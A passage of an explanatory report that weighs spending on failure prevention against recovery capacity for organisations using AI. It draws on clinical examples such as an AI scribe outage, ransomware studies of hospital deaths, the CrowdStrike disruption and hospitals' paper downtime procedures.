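# Recovery capacity versus prevention in organisations that depend on AI

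## What is the choice between preventing failures and recovering from them?

An organisation that relies on an AI system has to decide how to divide its safety money between prevention and recovery capacity. Prevention makes failures less likely, through testing, better components and more careful changes. Recovery capacity limits the harm once a failure has happened, and includes the means to carry on without the system, undo its mistakes and get it working again. The division is an old subject in engineering, and computer scientists were arguing over it for internet servers in the early 2000s. AI raises the same question in places such as clinics, where software now does work that people used to do by hand.

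### One failure, from cause to backlog

A clinic might use two AI tools. One drafts notes from consultations, which the clinician checks before they go into the patient's record. The other picks out urgent referral letters. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, launched a referral tool of this kind in July 2024. Mayo Clinic Magazine's *Accelerating Hope* describes how generative AI extracts the facts from each set of documents into a cover sheet, which a member of staff checks before the referral moves on. Mayo Clinic News Network reports that the tool flagged the case of a woman with stage 3 breast cancer as urgent, and that staff contacted her right away. Before the tool was introduced, staff processed faxes by hand.

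For the note-writing tool, a useful public account of a failure comes from Accurx (2026), a British company that sells software to GP practices (family doctors). Its product Scribe, which runs on AI from another company, Tandem Health, stopped working for 95 minutes on Monday 27 April 2026.

Before the failure, Tandem had made a change that raised the amount of memory its database needed for each request, and nobody noticed the problem. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls this kind of cause a fault. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it produces a failure, which is when the service that users receive goes wrong. During that time, the failure can still be prevented. Tandem could have tested the change under heavy load or used a staged rollout, releasing it to a small share of users or machines first so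 that a fault shows before it reaches the rest. A staged rollout might still have missed this fault, because the trouble appeared only when demand rose on Monday morning, and a small share of users may never produce that much demand.

The failure began at 10:13. The database ran out of memory, the sign-in service that depended on it issued invalid credentials, and clinicians saw an error message.

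Accurx posted a public notice within four minutes of declaring an incident, but some clinicians learned of the outage only when they tried to use Scribe. Spending on detection can support either prevention or recovery. Tandem promised afterwards to lower the level of memory use that sets off an alert, which would help prevent failures by giving engineers time to act before a database fills up. Accurx is looking at ways to show live status inside the product, which would add recovery capacity by saving clinicians some confusion after a failure has begun.

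Next the practices went into a degraded mode, a planned way of running a service at reduced speed or scope while a system is missing. The fallback, or substitute for the missing system, was the clinician's own typing. Accurx points out that clinicians are trained to keep notes as they go and that manual entry is the default when the tool fails. But its risk assessment describes a clinician who counts on Scribe in a complex consultation, takes no notes and leaves an important detail out of the record. It also warns that some clinicians may have had to rely on memory for earlier notes. The company rated the clinical risk as moderate. For the referral tool, the fallback would be people reading letters. They may read them just as well, but more slowly, so a patient with suspected cancer may have to wait. Money at this stage pays for staff hours, training, paper forms or a contract with a second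 AI provider.

Restoration means getting the service working correctly again. Tandem's engineers gave the database more capacity and reversed the change that had caused the trouble. This reversal was a rollback, the return of software, a model or data to an earlier working state. Accurx reports that full service returned at 11:48, though its risk assessment gives the time as 11:37. Rollback is quick only if somebody has kept the earlier version and knows which change to reverse, so some of the spending on restoration comes long before the failure.

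The next stage is clearing the backlog, which is easy to forget once the screens are working again. On 4 September 2026 a transcription provider that Scribe relies on slowed down, and notes arrived late for almost four hours. Accurx (2026) reported that the system had kept every recording in a queue and worked through them afterwards. Clinicians waited for their notes, but nobody had to rebuild a consultation from memory. In the clinic's referral office, clearing the backlog might mean spending an afternoon sorting the morning's letters while new ones keep coming. Storage for unprocessed work and a few spare hours of staff time help at this stage, but neither makes the next failure less likely.

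### Stopping a system, replacing it, undoing what it did

In April, the clinic recovered mostly by typing instead of using Scribe, then putting Scribe back. That was enough because the tool had produced nothing false. A false output leaves the clinic with more to do. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", and an AI scribe had dropped the first word. Even if the practice switched the scribe off that afternoon and had a corrected version the next day, the wrong diagnosis would still be in the letter and the patient would still believe it. Fortune (2025) covered a similar case involving Annie, a tool from Anima Health. The practice appears to have let factual errors into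 a patient's record, although the rules for such tools require a clinician to review the output first.

Stopping a system limits further harm, a fallback keeps the service going, and undoing repairs what the system has already done. Unlike the other two, undoing cannot begin until somebody has found the mistake. That makes it hardest in a silent failure, where a system keeps answering on time but its answers have become wrong. Rollback may also remove too much. If the clinic restored last week's copy of its whole record system, it would lose a week of good notes along with the false diagnosis. Instead, somebody has to correct the entry, write to whoever received it and speak to the patient.

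Stopping can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of July 2026, points out that an immediate stop may suit a fixed robot arm but endanger people when a robot is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. In those cases, the right response may be to retreat slowly, set the load down or hand over to a human.

A GP practice can get into the same position with its telephone. Some practices now use an AI receptionist, and have either diverted their number to the supplier or moved it there altogether. If the supplier's system stops, or the practice turns it off in alarm, patients' calls may go unanswered. NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) therefore advises practices to make clear continuity arrangements, including between the telephone company and the AI supplier, and to keep other routes open for patients who struggle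 with automated systems. It adds that the two suppliers will share responsibility for fixing problems, and that practices would do well to agree beforehand who does what.

A degraded mode also needs a stated limit on what it may be used for. According to the robot survey, a robot with a failed sensor has lost certain abilities and must not carry on with everything at lower speed. In the clinic, two receptionists sorting referrals by eye might be allowed to pull out suspected cancers and pass them to a doctor, but not to mark anything as safe to wait for a month. Without such a rule, staff tend to use the temporary arrangement for the whole job, including the parts it does badly. The survey's other condition is that work should resume only after the original problem is gone and somebody with authority has agreed. A clinic could test the restored referral tool on twenty letters that staff have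 already sorted before giving it the backlog.

### The availability formula

Engineers have a standard way of putting failures and repairs into one number. Availability, A, is the share of time for which a system works:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a service works normally between the end of one failure and the start of the next. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from the start of a failure until the service works again, including the time people take to notice it. Some writers use mean time to failure (MTTF) instead of MTBF, and the two mean the same thing here.

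Suppose the clinic's AI runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000 divided by 1,010, or 99.0%. If the clinic doubles the time between failures to 2,000 hours, availability becomes 2,000 divided by 2,010, or 99.5%. If it instead halves the repair time to 5 hours, availability is 1,000 divided by 1,005, which is also 99.5%. The results are identical because availability depends only on the ratio of the time between failures to the repair time. Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004), in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, make the general point that a tenfold cut in repair time reduces downtime as much as a tenfold rise in the time between failures. QNX's *Decreasing the MTTR* (2023) considers the extreme case, in which a repair time of zero gives 100% availability however often the system fails.

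That limiting case ought to raise some doubt about the formula, and the real outage raises more. The outage lasted 95 minutes of April's 720 hours, which gives 99.78% availability, exactly the monthly uptime that Accurx reported. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives 99.9% as an example of a contract term, which would allow only 43 minutes of downtime in a month. But these percentages count every hour of the month, including nights, when doctors are not seeing patients. Measured against the 210 or so core hours of English GP practices that month (8 am to 6.30 pm on working days), availability was about 99.2%.

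The formula also accounts only for unavailability. NHS England's list of technical risks for these tools includes output errors, integration failures and data loss as well, and a scribe that drops the word "null" all day would still score 100%.

Even for plain outages, the formula counts every lost hour equally, but harm is often uneven. Some harm is immediate. The patient most at risk on 27 April was arguably the one in the consulting room when Scribe went down, with a clinician who had written nothing, and halving the 95 minutes would not have helped. Other harm begins only after people have used up their slack. In the clinic example, doubling the time between failures and halving the repair time both give 99.5% availability. Over a year of continuous running, the first results in a little over four outages of ten hours each, and the second in nearly nine of five hours each. If referrals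 can safely wait four hours, the ten-hour outages produce about 26 harmful hours a year and the five-hour outages about 9, so faster repair is much better. If instead each failure does its damage in the first minute, prevention is better because it results in fewer failures.

Fox used the same gap to argue for recovery in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002). The auction site eBay had suffered a 280-minute outage that April. A six-minute outage every week would have produced about the same availability (slightly worse, at 312 minutes a year), but each would have affected far fewer users and probably none would have made the news. This argument is persuasive for an auction site, but less so for a surgeon or anyone else whose work suffers from the interruption itself.

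### The next unit of money

Even the strongest advocates of recovery want to keep prevention. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argue combatively that internet companies had focused too much on avoiding failures, but they call their approach complementary to traditional fault tolerance because well-tested software reduces the load on recovery, and recovery handles the problems that tests miss. Candea and colleagues say explicitly that they are not asking for less effort on debugging. Avižienis and colleagues, who take a more traditional view, conclude that every method of making systems dependable is imperfect and that combining them works best.

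People disagree about where to spend the next pound. Suppose a second provider would halve the clinic's repair time for £5,000 a year, while doubling the time between failures would cost £20,000. On availability alone, the second provider is clearly the better purchase, saving about 43 hours of downtime a year. Halving the repair time again, from 5 hours to 2.5, would save only about 22 more hours and might well cost more than £5,000. At some point, spending on prevention does more good. A full cost model would also have to put a price on the harm done in each hour of downtime.

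In an old comment on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, a reader signing as Eric, who links to a paper by the computer scientist Eric Brewer, recalls that Inktomi, an early search-engine company, concentrated on repair time. In this account, failures had already become reasonably rare, so working on faster repair was more productive, partly because engineers could try a change and see the result quickly. Another reader replied that the choice depends on the customer, and that large companies buying software care more about how rarely it fails.

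It can be hard to say whether a purchase counts as prevention or recovery. If the second provider takes over within a second, the supplier sees a fast recovery, but the clinician notices no failure. Fox points out that, in general, a short enough repair time in one layer of a system looks like a longer time between failures in the layer above. An organisation comparing prevention with recovery should therefore count the failures that reach the people it serves.

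An organisation should also ask which of the two it can control. The practices that lost Scribe in April had no say over the memory settings of a database at Tandem, a company many of their clinicians had probably never dealt with. To reduce the risk of an outage, they could choose a supplier carefully and write an uptime figure into the contract, but they could decide for themselves whether the doctor had a way to take notes at 10:14.

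## How much harm is done when hospitals lose their computers?

When Scribe failed in April 2026, GPs typed their own notes for 95 minutes. Some hospitals have lost nearly all their systems for weeks. Insurers and health services record admissions and deaths, so researchers can estimate how these outages affected patients. The hospitals lost ordinary systems, such as electronic records, laboratory software and scanners, so the evidence applies to AI only indirectly.

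Most of the harm comes from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until somebody pays. Comparitech, a cybersecurity research firm, counted 445 ransomware attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2025, the most in any year so far, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Deaths among patients already in a bed

The best estimate of deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of American ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. According to the published abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

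The focus is on patients already in hospital when an attack begins because they had no chance to go to another hospital. Once an attack is known, ambulances go elsewhere and the hospital cancels work, so the people who arrive afterwards differ from those who would normally have come.

Neprash and her co-authors compared the death rate of patients who were in a hospital on the day it discovered an attack with that of patients whose stays there had ended in the weeks before. They calculated the same difference at hospitals that had no attack at the time, and attributed any excess at the attacked hospitals to the attack. They used two comparison groups. The first consisted of similar hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region (a regional market for specialist care), which excluded neighbours that might have been taking in diverted patients. The second consisted of hospitals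 that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later.

Attackers do, to some extent, choose a particular kind of hospital. In the appendix to the published paper, Neprash and colleagues show that the 148 attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions in 2019, against 2,775 at the matched hospitals, and already had a slightly higher death rate (3.1% against 2.7%). These differences would bias the result only if attacks tended to come just as a hospital's patients were getting sicker, and nothing the team measured in the week before an attack predicted its timing.

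In absolute terms, the death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points on an average of 3.74% with the first set of comparison hospitals, and by 1.40 points on an average of 3.64% with the second. That is 13 or 14 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients already in hospital when the computers went down. The margin of error is wide, with a 95% range of about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000 for the first estimate.

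The total number of deaths depends on how many people were exposed. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 59 studies, cites the Neprash team's figure of 69 to 76 deaths over the six years, or about one a month. That is roughly one death for every two hospitals attacked. The figure counts only patients whose bills Medicare pays directly, so the full number must be higher.

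The "34–38%" figure overstates how much the attacks raised the risk of death for patients who were in hospital at the time, though the number of extra deaths is unaffected. The patients in a hospital on any one day include more of the very sick, because long stays are more likely to include that day. At the comparison hospitals, patients in a bed on the date in question died about 2 to 3 percentage points more often than patients who had already gone home, before any adjustment for how ill they were. Their expected death rate was therefore somewhere near 6%, and measured against that rate, the attacks raised deaths by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

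Two very large attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, might have driven the whole result. When Neprash and colleagues excluded both, the estimated rises were 1.15 and 1.26 points, slightly smaller and less certain than with them included. The estimate using the first set of comparison hospitals was then statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

In an earlier draft of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay looked separately at the 31 attacks, out of 74, in which news coverage mentioned diverted ambulances or delays to scheduled care. Deaths rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points in those attacks, roughly one and a half times the draft's estimate for all attacks. Many of the other attacks reportedly caused little or no disruption. The draft's figures deserve less weight than the published ones because the team later revised its estimates.

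This matters for how money is divided between prevention and recovery, because a hospital that can work well without its computers might turn a severe attack into a mild one. But the measure of severity came from news reports, and a hospital that diverts ambulances may be overwhelmed or may be protecting the patients it already has.

The draft also gives some indication of how the harm happens. Clinical staffing at the attacked hospitals did not change relative to the others, while the number of patients fell sharply. Care became more dangerous even though there were more staff for each patient, which suggests that missing information and slower work caused more of the harm than a shortage of staff. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, so doctors were probably making many decisions without the scans they would normally have ordered.

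In the draft, deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not rise. This is its most awkward result, because some rise would be expected if the attacks killed people who would otherwise have lived. The reason may be noise, since more people die over a longer window and a small change is harder to detect. It is also possible that some patients who would have died soon after going home died in hospital instead, perhaps because discharges took longer without computers. The published rise in hospital deaths is still the best estimate available, but the data do not show that all of those deaths were avoidable.

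### The hospitals next door

Patients turned away from a hospital after a cyberattack have to seek care elsewhere. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego County health system that had four hospitals and about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. Staff switched to paper records, ambulances went to other hospitals, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) compared 19,857 visits over twelve weeks at two nearby emergency departments. Both belonged to a different health system, and their own computers worked throughout.

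| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median time in the department, for patients then admitted | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
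| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, more than twice the rise in overall visits, so the extra patients were probably sicker than usual. The share of patients who left before seeing a clinician roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.1%. But the median time from arrival to a brain scan for stroke patients was 18 minutes during the attack, compared with 19 minutes before it, even though the departments had twice as many strokes to treat. Staff seem to have protected the most urgent cases and let other patients wait longer.

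The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Visits still averaged 239 a day in the month after the attacked system had fully recovered, well above the 218 a day in the month before the attack. Some of that increase may be a slow return to normal, and some may be a general rise in emergency visits that spring as the pandemic eased. The study also covers only one large attack in one county.

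Dameff and colleagues did not count deaths, but Neprash and colleagues did, for patients already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began. They found no significant rise under any of three definitions of a neighbour. Across all hospitals in the same referral region, the estimated rise was 0.13 points, and the margin of error allows at most about 0.4, a third of the rise at the attacked hospitals. For the nearest hospital, the estimate was close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of 0.9 points.

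The two findings are compatible. According to the draft, neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all of the emergency patients that attacked hospitals lost, and the strain led to longer waits. Waiting ten minutes longer kills very few people. Neprash and colleagues also averaged over dozens of attacks, many of them mild, whereas the San Diego attack removed a quarter of the region's hospital capacity at once.

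One result does point to deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues of patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. That fall is alarming, but one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the numbers are probably tiny. A few extra minutes in an ambulance also matter most in cardiac arrest, and an average over all inpatients could easily hide such an effect.

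An attacked hospital's own spending on recovery capacity can look adequate because neighbouring emergency departments, which it has not paid for, are treating patients it can't. This works much less well in the countryside. Admissions fell by similar amounts in the first week of an attack, 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones, according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* But Straw and colleagues quote research by Neprash's team in which the nearest hospital still working was four to seven times further from a rural hospital than from an urban one, in distance and travel time. Rural hospitals therefore have a stronger reason to pay for their own ways of working through an attack.

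### The day the neighbours went down too

Even in a city, the arrangement depends on neighbouring hospitals still having working computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows machines across dozens of industries, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. An event like this is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup.

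*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a system the researchers had already built to watch American hospitals for ransomware, which was running on the day of the outage. The system checks from outside, every three hours, which of a hospital's internet addresses respond. About as often, it contacts the interfaces through which other software requests patient records. The researchers flagged an outage when the number of responding addresses dropped far below that hospital's normal level, or when a record interface stopped responding.

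They found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, or 34%. Four researchers then tried to identify each of 1,098 affected services, mostly by looking at web addresses and page code. They judged that 239 of them (21.8%) were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and patient records and for monitoring babies before birth. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff rotas. More than half, 631, were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify, including donation pages and test versions of software.

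Most hospitals got their systems back quickly. Tully and colleagues report that 321 services (58.1%) were working again within 6 hours and that 43 (7.8%) were out for more than 48. These percentages come from *Errors in Results* (2025), a notice in the same journal that corrected the ones first printed. The 321 services are only 29% of 1,098, but both percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals whose trouble showed up in the address checks, so they probably describe hospitals and not individual services. For the 52 health organisations whose record interfaces failed, the median outage was 5.1 hours.

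Scanning a hospital from the internet has limits. An address that stops responding suggests that staff cannot use the system behind it, but some hospitals may have had workarounds that no outsider could see. Scans can also miss failures, because a ward's computers could all crash while the hospital's public servers answered normally. Checks every few hours give only a rough idea of how long a short outage lasted. The hospitals in the sample all used one brand of electronic record, Epic. The researchers had no patient data, so the study cannot show whether anyone died or came to harm.

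The study does show how widespread the disruption was, with a third of the hospitals in its sample in trouble on 19 July. In an ordinary ransomware attack, one hospital group fails and its neighbours take the patients. On 19 July, any hospital that had planned to send patients to a neighbour might have found the neighbour's computers down too. Organisations that rent an AI service from the same few suppliers should expect simultaneous failures like these.

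### When the laboratory fails

On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit almost all the IT systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for two large London NHS trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital. Synnovis is a pathology partnership between the trusts and the company SYNLAB. The hospitals' own computers kept working, but Synnovis did not restore every service until late autumn (Synnovis, 2025).

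The two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. GPs in six boroughs could not order blood tests. Other laboratories took on some of the work, and the last of the hospital testing moved back to Synnovis after about three months.

When Synnovis's laboratories could no longer match patients' blood to donors', doctors used type O, which NHS England describes as safe for everybody. This was sensible for each patient, but type O comes from a national stock, and the extra demand contributed to a shortage that also affected hospitals with no connection to Synnovis. The shortage was still going on when the laboratory systems came back.

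A year after the attack, NHS managers confirmed nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which involved patient harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025). They rated 155 of these as low harm, 14 as moderate and one as severe.

Digital Health News learned from King's College Hospital of one unexpected death among its patients during the attack. The trust investigated and found "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Headlines that linked the death to the attack were fair, but the trust did not say that the attack alone caused the death, or that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

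The London and American numbers measure different things. The NHS figures come from incidents that staff noticed and reported, and whose severity managers then judged. This method can pick up individual cases with a visible chain of causes, but it would almost certainly miss a rise of 13 deaths per 1,000, because none of those deaths need look unusual to ward staff. A statistical comparison of death rates can detect such a rise but cannot identify which deaths were the additional ones. The single death in London is therefore no evidence that the Synnovis attack was mild, and it is not comparable with the 69 to 76 American deaths.

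Most of the harm in both countries is not fatal. Straw and colleagues collected examples from 13 countries. At one cancer service, outpatient visits fell by 41% immediately after an attack, and visits for drug infusions fell by 63%. In some hospitals, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Among hip-fracture patients at another hospital, the rate of pressure ulcers rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. The reviewers did not combine these findings into one number, because survival rates, counts of cancelled appointments and nurses' accounts have no common unit. They repeatedly encountered two kinds of patient: people for whom a delay of minutes matters, such as those with strokes or major injuries, and people whose treatment depends on software and who can deteriorate quickly without it, such as those with diabetes or cancer.

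### Does a shorter outage do less harm?

Unlike these long failures, the WannaCry attack of May 2017 was over within a day, and the technical recovery was fairly quick. It infected more than 80 hospitals in the English NHS. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) calculated that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients per day that week, and found no rise in deaths.

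The evidence weakly suggests that fast restoration saves lives, with no measurable extra deaths after a day's disruption and many after weeks of it. But Ghafur and colleagues counted only deaths in emergency departments, while Neprash and colleagues followed patients on the wards, where the American deaths occurred. If the infected English hospitals had had an extra 13 deaths per 1,000 on their wards, Ghafur's figures would not have included them.

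An organisation would like to know the recoverable share, the part of a failure's harm that faster or better recovery could avoid. To estimate it, researchers would need to compare similar attacks on hospitals that had invested in regular drills in working on paper and tested backups with attacks on hospitals that had spent the same money on keeping attackers out. No study here makes that comparison. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, which covers the same years as the Neprash data, has the closest evidence on prevention. Attacked hospitals were larger and more profitable than the rest, but did not differ on measures of IT sophistication. This is weak evidence about prevention, since a hospital can have advanced records and poor defences.

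A database of attacks also leaves out those that good defences stopped, so research built on it can measure how much harm successful attacks do but not how much harm prevention avoids. Better evidence on recovery may be coming. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, reports that Neprash's group has won $2.4 million from the US National Institutes of Health to study rural hospitals and hospitals that serve poorer patients. Part of the money will pay for a survey of doctors at attacked hospitals, where prevention has already failed, about what helped them keep treating people.

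## Why does working on paper succeed in some hospitals and fail in others?

Hospitals ran on paper for most of their history, so a hospital without computers can in principle go on treating people. Its written instructions for doing so, called downtime procedures, are a planned degraded mode. Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* that American rules require a hospital to have such a plan but don't specify how to write or test it. Working on paper delays patients by a few minutes in some outages and by most of a day in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how many systems fail at once and how soon the hospital takes on less work. Practice should matter too, but there is less evidence for this than one would expect.

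### From the first frozen screen to the last typed-in order

Someone first has to decide whether there is an outage, because a frozen screen on one ward may be a single broken machine. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, a small on-call group confers within ten minutes of an alert, then either monitors the situation, calls in a larger team or starts the full disaster plan. The process appears in *Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), by AMC PSO, a patient safety body attached to Harvard's hospitals.

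A slow decision leaves some staff writing on paper while others are still typing, so nobody has the whole record. The intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London lost its clinical system for eight hours. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019), in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, report that the unit's own plan worked and that staff moved to paper, kept the service going and returned to the computers in an orderly way. But the network had failed only in patches, so at first nobody could tell whether the network or the main server was at fault, and there was no hospital-wide fallback plan. The day shift handed over to the night shift during the outage, and some knowledge of key events was lost when the day staff went home. The team concluded that the unit should have moved to paper sooner because of the handover.

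Once the hospital declares downtime, staff look for the latest copy of each patient's record. Many hospitals keep a read-only version on separate computers, but it stops updating when the main system fails. A nurse quoted by AMC PSO remembered a lot of uncertainty about when patients had last had their medicines, which can lead to a patient receiving a dose twice. After a cyberattack there may be no copy at all, although Larsen and colleagues note that hospitals' plans usually assume one will survive.

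Success on paper also depends on the forms. AMC PSO recommends a "downtime cart" on each unit, stocked with forms, labels, wristbands and reference sheets. An electronic order prompts the doctor for details such as the dose and timing, any of which can be left off a blank sheet. Forms also go out of date as the electronic system changes, and staff at the hospitals Larsen and colleagues studied complained of old versions mixed in with current ones.

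Working on paper is hardest for laboratory tests. Normally the computer prints a barcode for each tube, matches the result to the patient and sends it to the doctor. On paper, a nurse labels the tube by hand, a runner carries it to the laboratory, and a technician telephones the result or sends it back by runner. AMC PSO describes a case in which the label printer was down and staff assumed that one handwritten label on the transport bag was enough to identify the tubes inside. The laboratory reported results for the wrong patient, and a nurse caught the error only because nobody had taken blood from that patient.

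Larsen and colleagues measured test delays at a 300-bed American hospital that lost every system for about 48 hours in a 2016 ransomware attack and needed another 48 to restore them. They timed fifteen tests that emergency doctors commonly order and compared them with the same period a year earlier. Eleven took longer, by 62% on average, and troponin, which helps to diagnose heart attacks, took twice as long. The other four were faster, but on very few samples, and the average increase across all fifteen was about 39%. Even 62% is probably too low, because the timing stopped when the machine finished its analysis. Staff rarely wrote down when the result reached a doctor, and the people interviewed described delays of several hours.

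The laboratory could process about 6,000 tests an hour, and 15% of those needed a person. No hospital could find enough people to do the rest by hand, so the only remedy is to order fewer tests. Doctors and nurses kept ordering as usual because most did not realise that the laboratory was now doing everything manually.

A hospital that switches to paper loses two checks on drugs. Software normally compares each order with the patient's allergies, other medicines and usual dose, and a nurse scans a barcode at the bedside to confirm that the drug and the patient match. On paper, a colleague rereads each order, staff consult printed reference books, and a pharmacist monitors the most dangerous drugs. In another of AMC PSO's cases, a patient with a blood clot started on the blood thinner Coumadin while already taking a cholesterol drug that can strengthen its effect. No alert appeared, the blood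 tests came back slowly, and the patient bled internally. The blood bank also loses its electronic cross-checks. AMC PSO advises hospitals to set up a manual cross-check and make sure that staff know where the blood bank is.

A hospital working on paper keeps its workload manageable by cancelling planned operations and sometimes by sending ambulances to other hospitals, which may have no record of the patient.

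When the computers return, staff must decide which paper records to type in, which to scan and which to leave on paper, and somebody has to confirm each typed order. AMC PSO suggests restoring the pharmacy and laboratory systems before electronic ordering, and checking that drug records and test results are current before clinical staff see them. Otherwise a doctor may rely on a drug record that is missing two days of doses. At King's, copying the prescriptions back into the computer was slow and prone to error, and it tied up the unit's computer team.

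AMC PSO estimates that pharmacy and laboratory may need up to two or three staff hours to recover from each hour of downtime. At that rate, an eleven-hour outage would take 22 to 33 staff hours to clear, and a three-week outage would take about 1,000 to 1,500.

*Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of expert opinion in western Austria, describes downtime workarounds as a severe hazard because copying by hand causes more mistakes, which are harder to detect without electronic checks.

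### What staff reported, and what they left out

Larsen and a partly different team had earlier searched 80,381 safety reports from three years at a large health system in the mid-Atlantic states, and found 76 that staff had explicitly tied to an outage of electronic records. Some of the outages were scheduled, according to Davis in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*. Almost half of the 76 reports (37) concerned laboratory tests, and 11 concerned medication. In 35 (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure for the task or staff had not followed it. Only 21 (28%) indicated that staff had carried out the procedure successfully.

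Staff file a report when something goes wrong and seldom when a form works, so the 46% doesn't measure how often paper fails. In the 21 reports, staff followed the instructions and still had something to report, so some of the instructions must have been inadequate.

The total of 76 is almost certainly too low. Hospitals usually collect safety reports by computer, and busy staff stop filing them. AMC PSO describes an eight-hour outage in which the reporting system went down with everything else and the hospital had no paper version. Its managers learned three days after the outage that a patient had received the wrong drug and needed treatment for it. The nurse who caught the mislabelled blood result had not reported it either, because he thought such mistakes were bound to happen when the computer was down.

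### Three weeks without a laboratory system

That undercount matters for the best-known English case, the 2016 failure of the pathology system at a hospital that also ran the laboratory service for a neighbouring NHS teaching hospital. The teaching hospital had no electronic results for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 of its staff a few months later for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*. The paper does not name the teaching hospital, but it was probably in Bradford, where some of the researchers worked.

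The hospital had no agreed crisis plan, and its managers underestimated the failure at first, partly because IT failures were common. The laboratory normally handled about 2,000 samples a day and had relied on computers for 30 years. Managers eventually gave priority to departments such as emergency care, told everyone else to request only urgent tests, and brought in extra staff. The extra staff eased the pressure a good deal once they arrived.

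Surgeons received a flow chart showing which operations could proceed and which to cancel. Some improvised by doing the operations that needed no blood first, which left time to obtain blood for the others, and some used bedside blood-gas machines or a patient's old results in place of a new test. In the same-day unit, test results took six to eight hours instead of the usual two at most. Nurses there warned patients on arrival, let them wait at home or in the café, and phoned them when the results came.

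The hospital reviewed its incident reports and concluded that nobody had come to harm, but the interviews were less reassuring. A consultant pathologist described a patient who had unnecessary treatment, though no lasting harm, because the usual computer checks on samples were missing. Junior doctors thought they had probably given intravenous fluids to patients whose odd kidney results were normal for them, because the doctors could not see earlier results. Several staff on medical wards said luck and overtime had prevented a major incident.

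Surgeons felt much safer than staff on medical wards did, and Scantlebury and colleagues credit the clear guidance that surgeons had. That is plausible, but surgeons can also cancel operations, while medical wards have to keep caring for the patients they already have. In the American ransomware attacks, too, the extra deaths that researchers measured were among patients already in hospital.

The English hospital also had a narrower problem than a hospital under attack. It lost one service for three weeks, and its staff could work around the gap with other tests and records. Larsen's hospital lost everything for two days, including most of what staff would have used to improvise.

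### One breakdown, three emergency departments

The clearest comparison of fallbacks comes from a Swedish county that updated the electronic record used in its three emergency departments in November 2017. The update should have taken 44 hours, but the new version needed more server capacity than the county had, and the departments were without the system for 96 hours. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) includes measurements from before, during and after the breakdown because a study of staff workload had already begun there.

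All three departments recorded care on the same paper sheet. They differed in how they tracked who was in the department and in the staff they added.

| | Linköping (university hospital) | Norrköping (city hospital) | Motala (small rural hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the patient list | Shared digital ledger | None | Whiteboard |
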